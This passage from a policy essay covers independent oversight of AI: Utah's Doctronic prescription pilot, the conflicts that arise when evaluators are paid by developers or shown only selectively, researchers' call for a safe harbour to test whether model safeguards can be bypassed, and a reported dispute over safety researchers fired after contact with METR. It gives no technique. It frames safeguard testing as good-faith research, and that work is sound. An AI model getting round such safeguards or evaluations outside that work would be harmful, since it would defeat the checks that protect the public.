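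In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that doctors were still approving every renewal and that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety in each phase before starting the next. That condition is essential because reaching the 250th patient doesn't show that the system is safe if it has been making mistakes.

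Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but a system saves a doctor little time if the doctor must always check every prescription. It matters more whether the state would notice a decline in performance and return the system to an earlier stage, especially after the company updates its software. Utah says it can modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks.

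### Who checks the evidence

The first five months of results from the Doctronic pilot were encouraging, but they came from the company's own doctors. Those doctors may be honest, but they know which answer their employer would prefer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review.

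An independent evaluator needs enough access to find a problem. Many developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, but anyone testing how easily criminals could misuse the model has to try. Researchers who do so risk losing their accounts or being sued. In May 2024, about 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour to protect people who run such tests in good faith and report their findings responsibly.

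If a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator could lose its next contract by writing a harsh report. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing payment, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but it must then find money elsewhere. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself.

The evaluator must also be free to publish unfavourable reports. Suppose an evaluator gives a favourable report to 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. A favourable report is then 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. If the developer hires five such evaluators and shows the public only one favourable report, a dangerous model has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. The public is then only about 1.5 times as likely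 to see a favourable report for a safe model as for a dangerous one.

Researchers who advise on policy can have conflicts of interest too. Casper and colleagues point out that 5 of the 17 researchers who signed the 2024 article with Bommasani had unlisted ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. A note later added to the article said that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the affiliations. Readers needed to know about these ties to judge the article's call for stronger evidence before regulation, though the ties don't refute its arguments.

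Evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

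The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The effect on other employees may be the same either way, since anyone unsure of the rules will probably say less. Before an evaluation begins, the developer and the evaluator could agree in writing on which employees may speak to the evaluator, what they may disclose, and who outside the company will settle disputes.
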